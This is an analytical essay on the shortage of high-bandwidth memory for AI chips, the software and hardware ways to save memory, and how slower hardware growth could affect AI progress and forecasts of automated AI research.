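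DeepSeek's newest design stores much less. Only four of its 40 layers create a long-range cache, and the others borrow from them. Three of those four store one entry for every two tokens, while the fourth stores one per token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers at 4.5 bits (288 bytes), plus a search key of 128 numbers at 4.25 bits (68 bytes):

2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

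A conversation of 100,000 tokens then needs 89 megabytes, about 1/200 of Qwen3's original cache. The model also keeps a separate record of the last 128 tokens, which doesn't grow with the conversation. DeepSeek says the new model outperforms its predecessor, which had a cache four times as large. But the new model is also nearly twice the size and was trained on more data, which could hide some damage from the compression. DeepSeek acknowledges that larger models still do better on expert-level scientific tasks.

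### Using part of the model for each token

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, a tenth as many as Llama-3.1-405B, which uses all its weights for every token.

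The unused experts must stay in memory because the next token may need them. At 16 bits each, the weights of a 671-billion-parameter model take more than 1.34 terabytes (*FengHuang*, 2025). The bandwidth saving also shrinks with many users. Their tokens use different experts, so the system must read most of the model at each step, although that one read serves all of them.

Reductions in the calculation needed per token have encouraged developers to build bigger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token. Storing all the weights would take at least 800 GB even at 4 bits each, more than DeepSeek-V3 needs at 8 bits, because the company more than doubled the number of weights while halving the precision. However, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache and 27% of the calculation per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs.

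### Moving idle data to cheaper memory

When a user takes ten minutes to answer a chatbot, or an AI agent waits for a program to finish, the server can move the cache from HBM to its ordinary memory. Singh calculates that a B200 needs 25 seconds to rebuild Llama-3-70B's cache for a 128,000-token text, but only 0.66 seconds to fetch it from ordinary memory.

Storing a model's cache outside HBM is practical only while the model isn't using it to generate text. The link to ordinary memory carries about 64 gigabytes per second, 1/125 of the bandwidth of the B200's HBM, so a model that had to read its cache over that link for every token would be very slow. DeepSeek keeps idle caches on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours and reloads them when the conversation resumes.

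Some weights can also be stored in ordinary memory instead of HBM. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables that work somewhat like a dictionary of short phrases. The text determines which entries the model will need, so the system can fetch them from ordinary memory before the calculation reaches them. At 8 bits per parameter, this keeps nearly 200 GB out of HBM. Zhao and colleagues mention a more drastic case, in which all of DeepSeek-V3 runs on a $10,000 server with one consumer graphics card. It writes nearly 20 tokens per second, which is enough for one person but not for a business with many customers.

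Moving data this way replaces HBM with ordinary DRAM and flash, which are also scarce. It still saves silicon, because DDR5 uses less wafer area per gigabyte than HBM.

### Chips that use less HBM

Chip designers can avoid HBM by keeping the data on the processor in SRAM, a type of memory built from the same transistors as the logic. SRAM is much faster than DRAM but takes far more space per bit. Cerebras, which makes a single chip from an entire wafer, fits 44 GB of SRAM on it beside the processing circuits, while a wafer of HBM3 dies holds over 1,000 GB. Qwen3's 235 GB of weights would take six Cerebras wafers, before counting any caches. This design can be extremely fast, but it avoids the memory shortage by using more advanced logic, which is also scarce. Tesla's Dojo, another wafer-sized design without HBM, was very good at image recognition but poorly suited to language models, according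 to Patel.

Another approach is to use different chips for reading and writing, since reading a prompt needs much less memory bandwidth than writing a response. Huawei designed its 950PR for reading, and in 2025 Nvidia announced a similar chip, the Rubin CPX, with 128 GB of the graphics memory used in gaming cards. Agents make such chips more useful because agents read long files and program outputs but often write little.

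The reading chip then has to pass its cache to the writing chip. For Llama-3-70B and a 128,000-token prompt, Singh estimates that the cache is 42 GB and takes 0.84 seconds to send over a fast network link. At DeepSeek's 890 bytes per token, the transfer would take about 2 milliseconds. Smaller caches therefore make it more practical to split reading and writing between chips. The writing stage still needs HBM, so this approach only reduces the amount required.

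SanDisk and SK hynix are developing high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies much as HBM stacks DRAM dies and could hold much more data. For the first generation, SanDisk is aiming for 512 GB per stack and a read speed of 1.6 terabytes per second. A single stack could store all of Qwen3's weights. But flash responds slowly and wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights, which stay the same while a model runs, much better than a cache that grows with every token. SanDisk said in 2025 that it hoped to deliver samples in the second half of 2026, so the technology will do little to ease the present shortage.

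More radical designs would put memory on top of the processor or calculate inside the memory. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, expect these designs to reduce the energy used to move data, which now exceeds the energy used for calculation. They present the work as a ten-year programme.

#### Would slower memory be good enough?

Patel rejects ordinary DRAM as a replacement for HBM, arguing that bandwidth per wafer matters more than bits per wafer and that buyers won't accept slow models. He says the extra capacity would also be hard to use, because many GPUs already have spare memory and using it to serve more users would mean reading more caches at each step.

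Software savings weaken this argument somewhat. With eight DDR5 connections instead of HBM, Qwen3 could generate only about 25 tokens per second in the original example. Using 4.5-bit weights and cache raises that limit to nearly 60, which is faster than most people read. But the same savings would raise the HBM version's limit to 450 tokens per second, so anyone willing to pay for speed would still choose HBM.

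Some customers will wait for results if they pay less, so Patel's claim that nobody wants a slow model is too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered half-price batch processing since 2024 to customers who can wait up to 24 hours. Some of this work could run on slower chips. While HBM remains scarce, it would make sense to build those chips with DRAM that AI companies couldn't turn into HBM, such as output from lines without stacking tools, because the alternative may be having no accelerator at all.

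### Do savings reduce the need for memory?

Investors briefly thought software could reduce demand for memory when Google described a cache-compression method called TurboQuant in March 2026. Within hours, Micron's shares fell 3% and SanDisk's 5.7%, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026). Memory prices nevertheless kept rising. Du and colleagues later tested a 4-bit version of TurboQuant on Qwen3-4B. The model scored five points lower and generated text more than ten times more slowly than with an uncompressed cache. The test may understate the method's quality because they had switched off a setting that protects some layers.

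A common reply to hopes of saving memory is that efficiency increases total use. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that better steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption by making coal worth using for more purposes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists two conditions for such a rebound: an improvement in efficiency and demand that responds to price. For total use to rise, the response must be strong. If a method cuts both the memory and the cost per token by a factor k, and ε is the price elasticity of demand for tokens, then

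new memory use / old memory use = k^(ε − 1)

Total use rises only if ε is greater than 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects several estimates for cloud computing. Here is what each would imply if memory per token halved:

| Estimate | Elasticity | Change in total memory use |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud service in 2013 | 1.2 | +15% |
| Groups of virtual machines, highest average | 0.94 | −4% |
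| Groups of virtual machines, lowest average | 0.63 | −23% |
| Short-term and on-demand rental | about 0.5 | −29% |

Most of the estimates suggest that a rebound would cancel only part of the saving. None of them measures demand for AI, though, and people may respond more strongly over several years as they invent new uses. The table also assumes that the whole cost of a token halves. That is plausible when processors spend most of their time waiting for memory, and Du and colleagues got 2.4 to 3 times as much output from the same chips with a 4-bit cache. If a method saved only the cost of buying memory, which Patel put at about a third of big technology companies' capital spending, halving it would cut the total cost by a sixth. Total memory use would then rise only if the elasticity of demand were above about 3.8.

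AI usage has grown rapidly. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from most major developers, handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and nearly 14,000 times as many, 164 trillion a week, by October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Part of that growth came from customers joining the marketplace.

Falling prices don't seem to explain most of the growth. Demirer and colleagues found in 2025 that the average list price per token had stayed roughly constant, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). The average can stay level even as every model gets cheaper, if customers keep moving to better and more expensive ones. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) attributed the marketplace's earlier growth to wider adoption and more capable new models. These findings are consistent with better AI creating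 demand and efficiency making it affordable, but they don't show that efficiency alone caused the growth.

More efficient memory use also makes new applications possible. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes that personal assistants keep the caches of old conversations as long-term memory. For someone who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with Llama-3.1-8B, a year of caches would take 1.44 terabytes, which would be impractical if they all had to stay in HBM.

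The size of the rebound matters less during the shortage, because memory makers can sell everything they produce and total use can't exceed supply. Saving memory therefore changes its price and how much AI the world gets from it. The rebound will matter more once new factories open, because it will help determine whether there is enough demand to fill them.

#### Why a one-off saving buys only months

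A method that halves memory use does so once. Demand, meanwhile, keeps multiplying. If it grows g-fold each year, a saving by a factor k delays the need for more memory by

years gained = ln k / ln g

If demand for bandwidth keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for shipments, halving the bandwidth needed for each task would offset six months of growth. The 3.5-fold saving from a 4-bit cache would offset 11 months if it applied to everything the chip reads, and a tenfold saving would offset 20. Demand would then return to its earlier level and keep growing at the same rate.

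Savings that recur every year are different because they offset the growth itself. DeepSeek has come close to this by shrinking its cache 437-fold in just under three years, or almost ninefold a year. But the cache is now so small that shrinking it further would not help much. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the cache for a million-token conversation takes up 0.9 GB, while the main model's 552 billion weights take at least 276 GB even at 4 bits each. The caches of about 300 such conversations would take up as much memory as the weights. Lowering precision also has limited savings left, since going from 4 bits to 1 could reduce memory use at most fourfold.

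The industry also cannot count on denser memory chips. DRAM density once grew about 100-fold per decade but only doubled over the most recent decade, according to SemiAnalysis. The largest remaining savings would have to come from models that do the same work with fewer weights, which depends on better training methods.

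## What slower hardware growth would do to AI progress

AI companies can do more with their existing chips by saving memory, but they have also been adding chips quickly. How much a hardware slowdown would delay AI depends mainly on whether researchers need ever more hardware to discover better algorithms. If hardware growth slowed from threefold to twofold a year, a given milestone would take about 58% longer to reach if they do, and about 23% longer if they don't. Studies of past research offer evidence for both possibilities, and in 2026 the leading models improved unusually fast during a chip shortage.

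### How laboratories divide their chips

AI laboratories, the companies that develop the leading models, use chips in three ways. They train new models in large runs that can occupy a data centre for months. They run experiments, most of them much smaller, to find better training methods and data. They also run finished models for customers. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so a shortage forces laboratories to choose between them.

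Outsiders can see some of the rationing. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits on subscribers' use of its models. That October Microsoft told investors it expected to stay short of computing capacity until at least mid-2026. Google was so short of its own chips that it put Nvidia's GPUs in some of its data centres.

Revenue figures suggest that chips have become more valuable to the companies that have them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips grows about 4.1-fold a year, so each unit of hardware seems to bring in roughly twice as much as a year earlier. Better models and more efficient software would raise revenue per chip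 even without a shortage, so these figures are consistent with scarcity but don't prove it.

### What it costs to protect research

A laboratory can keep its research growing for a while by giving customers a smaller share of its chips. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power, split equally between research (including training) and customers. It wants the computing power for research to triple every year, but its total only doubles.

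| Year | Total | Research | Left for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 400 | 450 wanted | Nothing |

If research starts with a share s of the chips and needs to grow g-fold a year while hardware grows h-fold, the laboratory runs out of customers' chips after

years = ln(1/s) / ln(g/h)

With s at one half, that is 1.7 years. A laboratory that spends a quarter of its computing power on research could keep going for 3.4 years. Epoch AI similarly estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if laboratories gave them a larger share of their chips.

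Protecting research can cost a company much of its revenue. In year 1 of the example, an equal split would have given customers 100 units instead of 50. If revenue per unit stayed the same, the company would lose half its revenue. It would probably lose less, because it could raise prices and turn away the least valuable work first. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, halving the quantity sold would raise the price by about 41% and reduce revenue by 29%. A company whose competitors had spare chips would lose more, since its customers could leave.

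Lost revenue can also reduce later hardware purchases, because sales help pay for chips and persuade lenders to finance them. A laboratory that protects research this year may therefore have fewer chips for research in three years.

### The growth sum

Researchers often combine hardware and algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute. If a new training method needs only a third of the computing power to reach the same result, it counts as much as tripling the hardware. When hardware grows h-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows a-fold, the time to reach a milestone that needs M times today's effective compute is

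years = ln M / (ln h + ln a)

The table gives the result for a milestone that needs a thousand times as much.

| Case | Hardware per year | Algorithms per year | Combined | Time needed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3× | 3× | 9× | 3.1 years | |
| Only hardware slows | 2× | 3× | 6× | 3.9 years | 23% longer |
| Both slow in proportion | 2× | 2× | 4× | 5.0 years | 58% longer |
| Hardware slows, algorithms improve at twice the pace | 2× | 9× | 18× | 2.4 years | 24% shorter |

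The percentages are the same for any milestone. In the last row, AI systems do enough of the research to double the pace of algorithmic progress, which turns threefold growth a year into ninefold. Even a 37% faster pace, or 4.5-fold growth a year, would cancel out the hardware slowdown.

A reasonable estimate is that algorithmic progress has cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability about threefold a year. Barnett (2025) uses this figure in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

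The cases would differ much more in a severe hardware slowdown. If hardware growth fell from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold a year, as Europe 2031 projects, milestones would take 43% longer if algorithms still improved threefold a year, but 3.5 times as long if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to hardware growth.

### How much computing past discoveries needed

To find the answer, Barnett listed 36 past innovations that went into the initial training of two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original research paper to estimate the total number of calculations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

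Many important ideas needed very little computation. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, using a single machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

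Barnett then found that researchers could still have made about half of the discoveries with a limit of eight H100s, or with no more total computing than it took to train GPT-2. He concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the number of calculations rose 2.53-fold a year, with a likely range of 1.86 to 3.38. On that trend, the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ calculations, or about a month on 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. A leading laboratory with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for experiments could still run a hundred such projects at once. Slower hardware growth would therefore reduce the number of ideas it could test in parallel, but would not stop it from testing any particular one.

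The study probably understates how much computing power research needs. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, but laboratories also use computing power on ideas that fail and on checking whether successful ones still work in much larger models. He left out secret methods and everything after initial training, including reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. He also counted all innovations as equally valuable. If the half that needed more hardware produced most of the gains, the cap would have slowed progress more than the count suggests.

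### A forecast that ties algorithms to hardware

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a much more pessimistic result. They start from the time horizon, a measure by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, while the computing power that OpenAI used for research and training also grew exponentially.

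Their model assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate set by the computing power available for experiments. New ideas may also get harder to find as algorithms improve. Under those assumptions, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental computing power, which leads to a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

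Growth here means the exponential rate, so slowing from tripling to doubling each year cuts growth to 63% of its earlier value. This is the case in the growth calculation where milestones take 58% longer.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

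As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. A single relationship between training compute and time horizon explained about 91% of the variation among 30 data points, after allowing for differences between models and tests. Adjusting for how efficiently the developers trained each model raised this to 95%.

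This supports only half of the argument. Because the algorithms are the same within each family, the comparison tests whether more training compute lengthens the time horizon, but not whether computing power for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve, which is the assumption that produces the long delays. Hardware, research staff and algorithms grew together from 2019 to 2025, so the historical trend cannot separate their effects either. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes AI researchers could not speed up progress without more hardware.

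### Can more researchers replace missing chips?

If a laboratory could run millions of AI systems as researchers, they might design experiments so well that the laboratory needed fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other. When σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, as an accelerator needs its parts. When σ is above 1, either can largely replace the other.

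The difference is large. The table shows how total research effort would change if labour rose tenfold while computing power stayed the same, assuming the two start out equally important.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold |

At a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, it is probably a good substitute for labour.

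Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that AI researchers could make up for much of a chip shortage. But the number of experiments a laboratory can run at nearly the size of its best models may matter more than its raw computing power. Those models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay, even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make chips a hard limit.

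The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for experimental computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company could run in any year, and the second estimate depends on that number.

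### Do better algorithms work only at larger scale?

Slower hardware growth could also hold back algorithmic progress, because some methods bring small gains in small models and large gains in big ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts models save 10% at a small scale but are four times as efficient as ordinary models at 100,000 times that scale. If laboratories stopped building larger models, they would never get the full gain from such methods. Past estimates of algorithmic progress would also include some gains that came from bigger hardware if that progress relied on these methods.

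Davidson argues that the distortion is small, because companies probably compare each new model with one from only a few months or a year before. In his main example, again with invented numbers, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much computing power as in 2025. To match that model using 2025 methods, the company would need 3.3 times the computing power it used in 2026, so algorithms appear to have improved 3.3-fold. If it tested both sets of methods at the 2025 scale, the gain would be 2.5-fold.

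Given those numbers and a smooth change between the two scales, the measured gain would be about 3-fold if hardware doubled instead of tripling. Milestones would take 29% longer, which is much closer to the mild case than to the severe one. Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish data that would test his guess.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured efficiency gains by training small models with different combinations of publicly known methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. (This is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the analyst Dylan Patel.) Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold.

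The gap may exist because many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale. Patel and Han think better designs mattered mainly because they made it possible to train much larger models without the process breaking down. Small tests would miss this benefit, and Patel and Han's largest training runs took 10¹⁹ calculations, which one H100 could do in about seven hours. But they also used only public methods and fairly easy tests, so scale may not fully explain the gap.

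Better data may be easier to find without much hardware. Patel and Han cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements were the kind automated researchers could discover by trying different data and seeing what worked. They also warn that large models may benefit less from careful data selection, because they have room to learn from lower-quality text too.

### Faster progress during the shortage

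Progress in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the studies that predict a strong effect from hardware. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as in the data Whitfill and colleagues used. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, so at this pace models would reach a one-month horizon in the second half of 2027. Even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, they would reach it in 2028, five years earlier than in the slowdown forecast.

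These tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and progress on other tasks is slower. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study requires the same kind of judgement as designing a useful test, so a long time horizon doesn't mean that a model can run a research programme.

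OpenAI's data on pretraining, the first stage of training, show an even sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports its models' loss after this stage, a measure of how well they predict text. Lower loss means better predictions. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own computer code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

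Nothing suggests that OpenAI's hardware suddenly began to grow seven times as fast. One explanation is better research, perhaps with help from AI. gw (2026) proposes a less dramatic one in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. In gw's account, OpenAI had struggled for about two years to make its pretraining runs larger, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Solving the problem in early 2026 then let OpenAI use two years of ideas and spare computing power at once.

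The earlier data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's spending on computing more than doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025 without much visible effect on this measure. If gw is right, part of the rapid progress in 2026 came from hardware bought earlier, and a slowdown in deliveries might take a year or two to show up in new models.

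Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful because it leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Broader indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss data. To explain this mismatch, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

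#### How much is AI speeding up its own development?

After Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data in October 2026, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further. If that is right, a chip shortage had not yet cancelled out the speedup from AI at one of the companies that needs chips most.

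Outsiders can't properly check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's progress may have sped up because the company was catching up on reinforcement learning, with AI agents contributing less than METR thinks. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI had produced that acceleration and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, about two, a year later. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, but the public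 data fit both explanations.

#### Why 2026 is a weak test

AI progressed quickly in 2026 even though chips were scarce. But a shortage only means that buyers want more chips than they can get, which can happen even when supply is growing quickly. The leading laboratories still added a great deal of hardware that year, while other buyers bore much of the shortage, so 2026 doesn't show what would happen to AI progress if supply grew slowly.

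Nobody knows how fast the same laboratories would have progressed with all the chips they wanted. The 2026 results count against a simple version of the proportional rule, since time horizons began to grow about twice as fast without a matching jump in hardware growth. Reinforcement learning could explain this if it gave laboratories a productive new way to use computing power. In that case, there would be one burst of fast progress, and then growth would depend on hardware again.

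### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasts of automated AI research now differ by at least five years.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | November 2025 | One-month time horizon in 2033 | Algorithmic progress slows with hardware |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | Growth in time horizons slows in 2026 or 2027 | Reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of computing power |
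| Thomas Kwa of METR | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research by about 2032 | A simple model with eight parameters |
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2026 | No self-sustaining acceleration yet, but possible soon | AI doesn't yet help research enough |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than the best human AI researchers in 2027 | Progress at Anthropic has already sped up |

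*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) has the shortest forecasts. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. The team translated METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even their most aggressive earlier model had given that result a less than 4% chance. They then extended several trends, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does and its employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027.

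Several of these methods depend on the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, all of the dates would be too early. Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. None of the dates allows for a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Cunningham and colleagues study how much one generation of AI helps to produce the next. They find that progress could accelerate without more people or hardware if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9%. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by about 4, while a 9% gain would multiply it by about 2.4. The estimate is rising, though, and it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Cunningham and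 colleagues list shortages of computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI systems that do research among the reasons the acceleration might stall.

The last of these matters even if AI turns out to be an excellent researcher. A laboratory can't hire more AI researchers without chips to run them on. Whitfill and Wu express the number of copies as

copies = algorithmic efficiency × chips set aside for them / computing power per copy

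If better algorithms triple efficiency while the number of chips stays the same, a laboratory can run three times as many copies of an AI researcher. A chip shortage therefore limits how many copies it can start with, but the number can still grow as algorithms improve. The laboratory also needs those chips to run the experiments the copies design and to serve paying customers.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's figure for the doubling time was still 3.6 months in November, so the slowdown hasn't appeared yet, but the forecast allows another year. Kwa's model, described in METR's *Notes*, also predates the evidence from Anthropic.

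Timing may matter as much as the size of the effect. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will be doing most AI research before EUV machines or money become the limit on chip output, and the main question will be how much it can achieve with the chips already installed. If automation takes until the 2030s, laboratories will face several years of slower hardware growth with mostly human researchers, and the proportional rule will apply for longer.

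The two views predict different things for the next slowdown. If growth in laboratories' hardware fell from threefold to twofold a year, then under the proportional rule the doubling time for time horizons should lengthen from 3.6 to about 5.7 months, after a delay while new models are trained. If the doubling time instead stayed near 3.6 months for a year or more, researchers would evidently be making up for the missing chips in other ways. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each laboratory uses for experiments, training and serving customers, which the companies rarely publish.
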